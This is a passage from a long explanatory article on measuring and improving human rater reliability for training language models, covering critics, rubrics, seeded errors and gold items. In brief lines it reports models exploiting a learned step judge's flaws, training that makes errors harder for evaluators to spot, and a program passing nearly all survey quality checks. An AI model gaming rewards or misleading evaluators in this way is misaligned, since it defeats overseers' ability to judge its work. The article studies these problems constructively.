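Giving this feedback took about six minutes per question, about the same as comparing four answers in pairs. The specific feedback was easier for a model to learn from. A reward model for completeness predicted people's judgements 70.9% of the time, while one for overall preference did so 57.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

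The gain in the final model was smaller. On 200 questions, workers compared its answers with those of a model trained on overall preferences. They found its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, a difference that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. They rated its answers better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, but chance would produce a difference that large about 30% of the time.

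Separate rewards can conflict. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, the answers became about 76% longer because the model copied large parts of the passages. When they removed the reward for factual accuracy instead, the model answered more directly but made up more information. A developer who asks about only one kind of fault may therefore make another kind worse.

### Labels for steps of reasoning

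In mathematics, a rater can judge each step of a solution. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues (2023) with first showing that checking steps separately improves mathematical reasoning. People labelled 800,000 steps for that work, and the resulting model solved 78% of a sample of competition problems, significantly more than a model trained only on whether final answers were right. Active learning made the labelling more efficient.

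People now supply fewer of these labels. Researchers often estimate a step's value by restarting the model from that point, as described earlier, or check the step with formal verification tools. Some newer step judges also explain what is wrong before giving a verdict. According to *PRO-Step*, this work still focuses on formal reasoning, where logic can show whether a step is right. A step that relies on a retrieved document is harder to judge because the judge has to check both the reasoning and the evidence.

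A learned step judge also has the weaknesses of any reward model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit the judge's flaws without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that such judges often fail on mathematics harder than the problems they were trained on. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore replaces the learned judge with programmed checks of what each step should return. For example, a program can check with certainty that a step returned a date, but someone still has to check that the date is correct.

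### Comparing two answers

People use rating scales differently, so many developers ask raters which of two outputs is better. A comparison removes some of these differences because, in the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, the choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B has 1.2, the gap is 0.8 and the chance that a rater prefers A is 69%. A generous rater might score both answers 3 points higher, but the gap and the 69% chance would stay the same. A rater who exaggerates differences, so that the gap is 1.6, would choose A 83% of the time, but A still ranks above B. Fitting the model reverses the calculation, so if raters choose A in 69 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is ln(69/31), or 0.8.

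The same cancellation hides errors that both answers share. If A and B cite the same invented study, and a rater takes 1.5 points off each for it, the gap is still 0.8, so the choice does not show the rater's objection, however strong it was. An error in only one answer also has no effect on the choice if the rater overlooks it. A comparison between two long answers is still an overall judgement, so one false sentence can easily count for less than a better style.

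If raters compare an answer with a corrected copy, the error is the only difference between the two. This avoids all of these problems except that raters can still overlook the error. Someone has to find and correct the error first, so this method works best for errors inserted on purpose and for testing raters.

Comparisons are not always more reliable than ratings either. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected both for the same 800 translations. Sixteen students rated each translation from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the translations in 400 pairs.

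| Measure | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for personal scales | 0.28 | – |
| Agreement with their own earlier answers (alpha) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Raters who compared pairs were more consistent with themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement between raters was almost the same for both methods until Kreutzer and colleagues adjusted each person's ratings for that person's average and spread. This correction removes much of the personal variation that a comparison also removes.

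The pairs should have been fairly easy to compare, because Kreutzer and colleagues had chosen translations of similar length that differed a lot in quality by an automatic measure. Raters still struggled when both translations had errors. A "no preference" answer gave the learner no information about whether both translations were good or both bad. People using the five-point scale had trouble deciding how many points to take off for a long sentence with only a few essential errors.

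Training on the five-point ratings also worked slightly better, probably in part because 800 translations produce 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. The experiment was small, and its result may not carry over to chatbot answers, but it shows that developers shouldn't assume comparisons are more reliable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) notes that well-known work on training summarisers with preferences had not evaluated how reliable those preferences were.

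The best kind of feedback may also vary between items. Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, trained a second program to choose which kind to request for each sentence, weighing the human effort required against how much the translation model would learn. In experiments, this was more efficient than active learning or full supervision.

### Rubrics and checklists

Raters who find the same error may still disagree about how much it matters. A rubric that defines each grade in writing may reduce this disagreement. Fox and colleagues needed to grade how serious it would be to leave each fact out of a clinical note. Without a rubric, two language models hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.18). With one, Fox and colleagues report a kappa of 0.66. The two comparisons used different pairs of models and different facts, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement.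 Two clinicians later applied the same rubric to 32 findings. They matched the existing grade exactly on 25 and were never more than one grade away.

Splitting an overall judgement into a checklist of questions does not guarantee a more accurate judgement. One of Fox and colleagues' model judges wrote roughly 25 questions for each consultation and then answered them. It preferred the correct note to one with a missing fact 64.7% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the eight simpler judges (63.4%). When the error was an added or altered fact, it preferred the correct note 74.4% of the time, less often than any of the eight.

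People can also fill in a checklist from their overall impression, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers seem to have done. Asking raters to mark the words that justify each objection makes this harder. Freitag and colleagues think this requirement stopped their translators from penalising translations merely for being less literal.

### Help from an AI critic

A rater who misses an error may still recognise it when someone points it out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries and showed the criticisms to human raters. Raters with this help found about 50% more flaws. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

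Most of the flaws that assisted raters reported came directly from the model. That is a problem if the raters didn't check each criticism, because the model can be wrong. When asked for a criticism, Saunders and colleagues' model produced one even for a perfect answer, so the researchers also trained it to judge whether an answer had flaws and whether a criticism was valid.

An invented example shows why checking matters. Suppose a rater working alone catches 30% of bad items and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. A critic objects to 60% of bad items and 20% of good ones. A careful rater accepts 80% of the criticisms of bad items and 25% of the criticisms of good ones, while a trusting rater accepts them all. If the rater's own mistakes are independent of the critic's, and one item in 20 is bad, the results are:

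| Rater | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of flagged items that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| With the critic, careful | 64% | 15% | 19% |
| With the critic, trusting | 72% | 28% | 12% |

The trusting rater catches the most errors, but a smaller share of their flags are right than of the unaided rater's. By the rule for random errors, a model would need about 25 times as many labels from the unaided rater as from a perfect one, 5 times as many from the trusting rater and 4 times as many from the careful one.

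AI critics can now find errors that paid raters miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each task and sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge. The AI critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

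Help from a critic may also make raters search less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error. If κ is five minutes, a rater who checks for 15 minutes finds 95% of errors. In this model, a rater who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 11.5 minutes. But a check of 3.5 minutes finds only half of the errors, so ten times as many get through.

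Lijo tested this with AI reviewers that checked figures in short business briefs. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, a reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People may behave differently, but a critic that reports no problems could also lead them to check less. Developers can reduce this risk by recording the rater's own judgement before showing the criticism, which also keeps the critic from influencing that judgement.

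### When the error is something missing

A critic's reassurance is most dangerous when the critic can't see the error. One such error is a missing fact, which model judges struggled to notice in the study by Fox and colleagues, who suggest that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note leaves it out, every sentence in the note may still be true.

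Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it more likely to find fault with any note. Fox and colleagues had more success when they had the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. A model can answer a specific question, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?", by searching the note.

| Task given to the model | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
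|---|---|---|
| Check that the note is supported | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Check that it is supported and complete | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The second method seems to catch the most omissions, but it also flags nearly a third of correct notes. By the rule for random errors, training would need about 96 of its labels to replace each perfect label, compared with 21 for the separate checks and 11 for the single prompt. The separate checks identify the missing fact, so a person can quickly confirm it. The single prompt costs about a tenth as much, but it depends on the model reasoning before it answers. Without that reasoning, the model chose the correct note only 54.9% of the time.

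Both methods still miss most omissions, especially when a fact appeared in two places in a note and only the less important mention remains. For example, a finding may be missing from the examination section while the conclusion still refers to it. Results also vary between models. A model from a second family, given a simpler prompt, flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of correct ones.

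Fox and colleagues tested these methods on models, but a list of facts could also help human raters, who would no longer have to remember the whole consultation while reading the note. An expert would need to check the list, since raters won't look for a fact that is missing from it.

### Matching the question to the error

| Type of error | Form of question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement in a long answer | Does the source support this clause? | Slow, and the rater needs a reliable source |
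| A wrong word or phrase | Mark the words and grade how serious the error is | Raters disagree about exactly which words are wrong |
| A faulty step in a solution | Is this step correct? | Hard to answer outside formal reasoning |
| A missing fact | Does the answer contain this fact from the list? | Fails if the list is incomplete |
| An unsuitable tone or style | Which of these two answers do you prefer? | Faults that both answers share cancel out |
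| A fault that both answers share | What is wrong with this answer on its own? | Differences in personal scale return |
| An error that the rater is likely to overlook | Is this criticism from an AI critic correct? | The rater may trust the critic too much |

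## Testing raters before training on their ratings

Any of these questions can fail with a particular group of raters, so a developer should test the question and the raters together. Heuer and Breiter advised checking how well users give feedback before training on it, but did not say how. The four steps below combine methods from the studies already described and from crowdsourcing research. Nobody seems to have tested them as a single procedure.

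### Step 1: build examples with known errors

The developer first lists the errors that would do the most harm if the trained model made them. For a chatbot that answers health questions, these might be invented references, unsafe doses and missing warnings. The developer then prepares good answers, answers that are bad throughout, and good answers with one error deliberately added. Ratings of the bad answers show whether people understand the scale. The answers with one added error test whether the scores can teach a model about a single fault.

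The best mixed answers are copies of good ones with one error added. An expert has to check the good answers first and correct any errors already in them. Each type of added error should appear at several levels of subtlety. For example, an obvious invented reference might name an absurd journal, while a subtle one might credit a real researcher with a paper that doesn't exist. No rater should see two versions of the same answer.

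### Step 2: collect ratings under real conditions

During the test, raters should use the real interface at their usual pace, and errors should be about as common as in real output. In Epping and colleagues' experiment, people missed fewer cancer cells when half of the items with known labels contained one, so a test in which half of the answers are flawed would probably overestimate how well raters catch errors.

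Testing raters at realistic error rates takes many ratings. If one answer in ten contains an error, getting 200 ratings of flawed answers takes 2,000 ratings in total. If one in 200 does, it takes 40,000. A developer who can't collect that many could test raters on sets where 50% and 10% of the answers contain errors, and see how far the hit rate falls. A steep fall suggests that the hit rate will be lower still in ordinary use.

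A company also can't show patients an unsafe dose to find out whether they notice. It can instead recruit similar people to use a copy of the app, and tell them afterwards which answers were false.

### Step 3: report each type of error separately

The results should include the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the AUC for each type of error and level of subtlety. If raters choose between two answers, the share who pick the clean copy over the flawed one serves the same purpose as the AUC.

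One overall figure for agreement or accuracy would hide the failures when most answers are sound.

### Step 4: check whether raters miss the same errors

Several people should rate each flawed answer. If the miss rate is m and raters err independently, two of them will both miss an error m² of the time. The correlation between their misses is

ρ = (share of pairs who both miss − m²) / (m × (1 − m))

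If two raters each miss 70% of errors independently, both will miss the same 49% of errors. If they actually both miss 60%, the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.11/0.21, or about 0.5, and a crowd, however large, provides only about as much information as two independent raters. The developer should calculate ρ within each type of error and again across all types, because raters may tend to miss the same type.

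### How many seeded errors are enough

To estimate a hit rate p to within w in either direction, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

judgements of flawed answers. For a hit rate of 30% and a margin of ten percentage points, that is about 80. A margin of five points takes about 320. These numbers apply to each type of error separately.

The formula assumes that every judgement comes from a new rater looking at a new error. If k people rate each error and each person rates j errors, the number has to be multiplied by

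1 + (k − 1) × ρ_error + (j − 1) × ρ_rater

where ρ_error is the correlation between judgements of the same error, and ρ_rater is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With five raters per error, four errors per rater and correlations of 0.3 and 0.1, the multiplier is 2.5. The 80 judgements become 200, which 50 people can supply by each rating four of 40 errors.

Extra raters can't make up for too few errors. If ρ_error is 0.3, ratings of ten errors give no more information than 33 independent judgements, so the margin can't fall below about 16 points however many people take part. Set-level scores can require far larger samples, which is why the news experiment had so little power to detect one bad story.

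### A worked decision

Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on ratings of "good", "not sure" or "bad". About one answer in ten has an error, usually a contradiction or an invented reference. Before the test, the company decides to use the ratings for a type of error only if the hit rate is clearly at least 20 points above the false alarm rate. Training would need at most 25 times as many labels as with perfect raters, by the rule for random errors.

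Fifty people each rate 72 sound answers, four answers with a contradiction, and four answers with an invented reference. In a later session, each person rates two answers that are bad throughout. Every answer gets five ratings, and a rating of "bad" counts as a flag.

| Answers | Good | Not sure | Bad | Share flagged | AUC against sound answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2,880 | 360 | 360 | 10% | – |
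| Bad throughout | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90% | 0.92 |
| One contradiction | 60 | 20 | 120 | 60% | 0.78 |
| One invented reference | 156 | 20 | 24 | 12% | 0.51 |

For contradictions, the sound answer has the higher rating in 62% of pairs and the same rating in 31%, so the AUC is 0.62 + 0.31/2, or about 0.78.

With the multiplier of 2.5, the margin is 11 points for contradictions and 7 for invented references. The hit rate for contradictions is therefore at least 49%, which is 39 points above the false alarm rate, so those ratings pass. The hit rate for invented references is at most 19%, only 9 points above the false alarm rate, so those ratings fail. The false alarm rate has its own margin of about 3 points, which is too small to change either result. If the range for either hit rate had crossed the 20-point line, a decision would have required more data.

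If the company had tested the raters only on answers that were bad throughout, it would have seen an AUC of 0.92 and started training. Overall accuracy in the main session would have been little help, since the raters were right about 85% of the time and approving every answer would have been right 90% of the time.

The company then counts how many of the five raters flagged each flawed answer:

| Raters who flagged the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
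|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a contradiction | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Answers with an invented reference | 22 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between raters' misses is 0.06 for contradictions and 0.03 for invented references, but 0.29 when the two types are pooled. So the raters all tend to miss invented references, but otherwise their errors are almost independent. Combining their ratings works well for contradictions. Flagging an answer when at least two of the five raters flag it catches 35 of the 40 contradictions, and would wrongly flag about 8% of sound answers if false alarms are independent.

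The company can train on the ratings to reduce contradictions, but the raters also approve answers with invented references. So it has someone look up every reference and marks answers with invented ones as bad, whatever the raters thought. It could also give raters a search box, ask them whether each source exists, and test their answers in the same way.

### Gold items during the real work

Gold items let a developer keep checking raters after the first test, and a program can grade the raters' responses to them automatically. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of methods, notes that gold items are difficult and costly to make, and describes a proposal to generate them from data already known to be correct. One way to do this is to put deliberate errors into checked answers.

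Hidden gold items look like any others, and raters aren't told whether they got them right, so their scores on these items measure their ordinary work. With visible gold, raters see the right answer after submitting their own, which also trains them. Their later scores show how well people rate with feedback, and live users who get none may do worse.

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested visible gold on a task with some resemblance to finding errors in a long answer. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, drew a box around every face in photographs with between one and 14 faces. The more faces there were, the larger the share that workers missed. The accuracy score is the overlap between a worker's box and the correct one, with zero for a missed face:

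| Method | Average accuracy (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 73.7 |
| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low basic pay and a bonus for each correct face | 59.5 |
| Photographs split into smaller tasks (two versions) | 71.7 and 67.5 |
| Workers adding to one another's boxes | 55.6 |
| Visible gold in one task out of five | 75.5 |
| Visible gold with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

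Only visible gold improved on the ordinary task. The most successful version changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Some of the gain may also have come from losing poor workers, since many people who were shown visible gold quit after a few tasks, and the last version could block those who kept failing. A developer who hires raters can accept losing some of them, but a company that relies on its users' ratings can't replace those users.

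Workers' accuracy declined over time when all the gold items came at the start but held steady when gold items appeared regularly, so a test at recruitment is not enough. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a worker gives. Someone who rates 100 answers would therefore get ten gold items. If one in ten of those is flawed, the developer will have only one flawed answer from which to estimate that person's hit rate.

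Workers can also learn to recognise gold items. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that lets workers pool what they have seen, which exposes the gold items because their number is limited. Workers who used it spent more time on the gold items but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. Even so, their scores on the gold items would probably overstate their accuracy on the others.

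Easy gold items are a bigger problem when raters need to detect subtle errors. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good workers did significantly better than poor ones on harder tasks, but the two groups hardly differed on easy ones. Suppose one rater catches 95% of obvious errors and 50% of subtle ones, while a second catches 93% and 10%. If nine in ten errors in the gold set are obvious, the raters will score about 91% and 85%. Both would pass with a pass mark of 80%, although the second misses 90% of subtle errors.

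*On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) recommends that researchers report how they chose their gold items, how often these appeared and what score led them to exclude a worker. Reporting a hit rate for each level of subtlety would also be useful.

### Raters who ask a language model

Raters may use a language model to answer a developer's test without the developer knowing. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied its text or pasted in text from elsewhere. Based on these records and participants' own admissions, the researchers suspected 8% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. Each figure comes from about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions. About 41% of the Mechanical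 Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

Participants suspected of using a model were less likely than the others to answer a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly (67.4% against 90.9%), even though current models got it right. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest. A rater could likewise submit a thoughtful comment with a random score.

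The available remedies are weak. Suspected AI use on Prolific fell from 8% to zero when participants were asked not to use AI, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance. When the researchers blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Speed is an uncertain sign of AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowds, and 44 of 100 had noticed AI-generated ones. Most of those 44 cited unusually fast work as a sign, but Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were, if anything, slower than the others.

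*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work, and that an internal document told reviewers not to use AI-detection tools because the tools are unreliable. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. These are a few anonymous accounts, so they can't show how common either practice is.

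Programs could also take part with no person involved. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that passed 99.8% of quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that monitors its members. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. It is less reassuring about people with genuine accounts who consult a chatbot.

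Raters who copy a language model's answers are hard to detect, because ratings contain no prose to inspect and raters who copy the same model will agree with one another. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test. The developer has a language model label the items, groups those with the same label, and checks whether two raters agree more often on the same item than on different items from that group.

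Suppose the model calls 100 answers good, and two honest raters each flag 30 of them as bad, including 20 that both flag. The raters agree on 80 of the 100 answers. Their verdicts on different answers would match 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), so each rater scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A rater who copies the model calls all 100 good. That matches an honest rater's verdict 70% of the time, whether they judge the same answer or different ones, so the copier scores zero.

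The method worked well on simulated raters who cheated by copying a model or answering at random. It is less reliable when raters and the developer use different models, or when raters mix a model's answers with their own judgement in more complicated ways.

Raters who use a model to produce their labels may still pass a test with seeded errors, because models catch some errors better than people do. If the developer only wants facts checked, these labels may be good enough, though asking the model directly would be cheaper. They are no use for learning what people prefer. They also repeat the model's mistakes, so some gold items should contain errors that people catch and current models miss.

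### Why a pass expires

Training on ratings removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the others. Suppose the company's chatbot contradicts itself and invents references equally often, so its raters catch 36% of its errors. If training removes 90% of the contradictions and none of the invented references, the same raters will catch 16% of the remaining errors.

The same type of error can also become harder to recognise, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained models on an imperfect reward. When they rewarded the programming model for correct code instead, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Rewarding correct answers to the story questions left the explanations unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". A developer can't predict these changes by testing evaluators on the old model's output.

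So the developer needs a new test after each round of training. Experts look for errors in a random sample of the new output, especially in answers that raters approved, and the developer seeds new examples modelled on the errors they find. If experts find no serious error in 300 randomly chosen approved answers, probably fewer than 1% of all approved answers contain one. Repeating the test with the old seeded errors would show only whether the raters had changed. The developer also needs a new test when the interface, the instructions or the group of raters changes.

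### Cost, artificial errors and raters on their best behaviour

The worked example needs 4,100 ratings. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers who judged uses of the word "they" cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 per 100 usable examples, because the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 people. At those prices, 4,100 ratings would cost between $1,700 and $3,800. Rating long answers would cost more, and paying an expert to check the sound ones might cost more still. Poor vetting can also be expensive. Local students in the same study charged $68.75 per 100 examples, which was more than the crowd workers' initial price but less than their price once the discarded work was counted.

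A small pilot can also catch the worst failures. If 20 people each see a different error of one type and no more than two notice, the true hit rate is almost certainly below 50%, because a 50% hit rate would produce a result this low only about 0.02% of the time.

Seeded errors are artificial, so they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The developer can reduce this problem by copying the kinds of error that experts have found in the model's output. The developer can also include some of those real errors unchanged and compare how often raters catch each type. If raters catch 60% of seeded errors and 30% of real ones, the seeded ones are too easy to spot.

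People may concentrate harder when they know someone is testing them. Mixing test items into ordinary work helps, and raters can know that checks exist without knowing which items are checks. They may still take some extra care, which would usually make the results look better than their everyday performance. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, and a developer whose raters only just pass should assume they will do worse in ordinary use.
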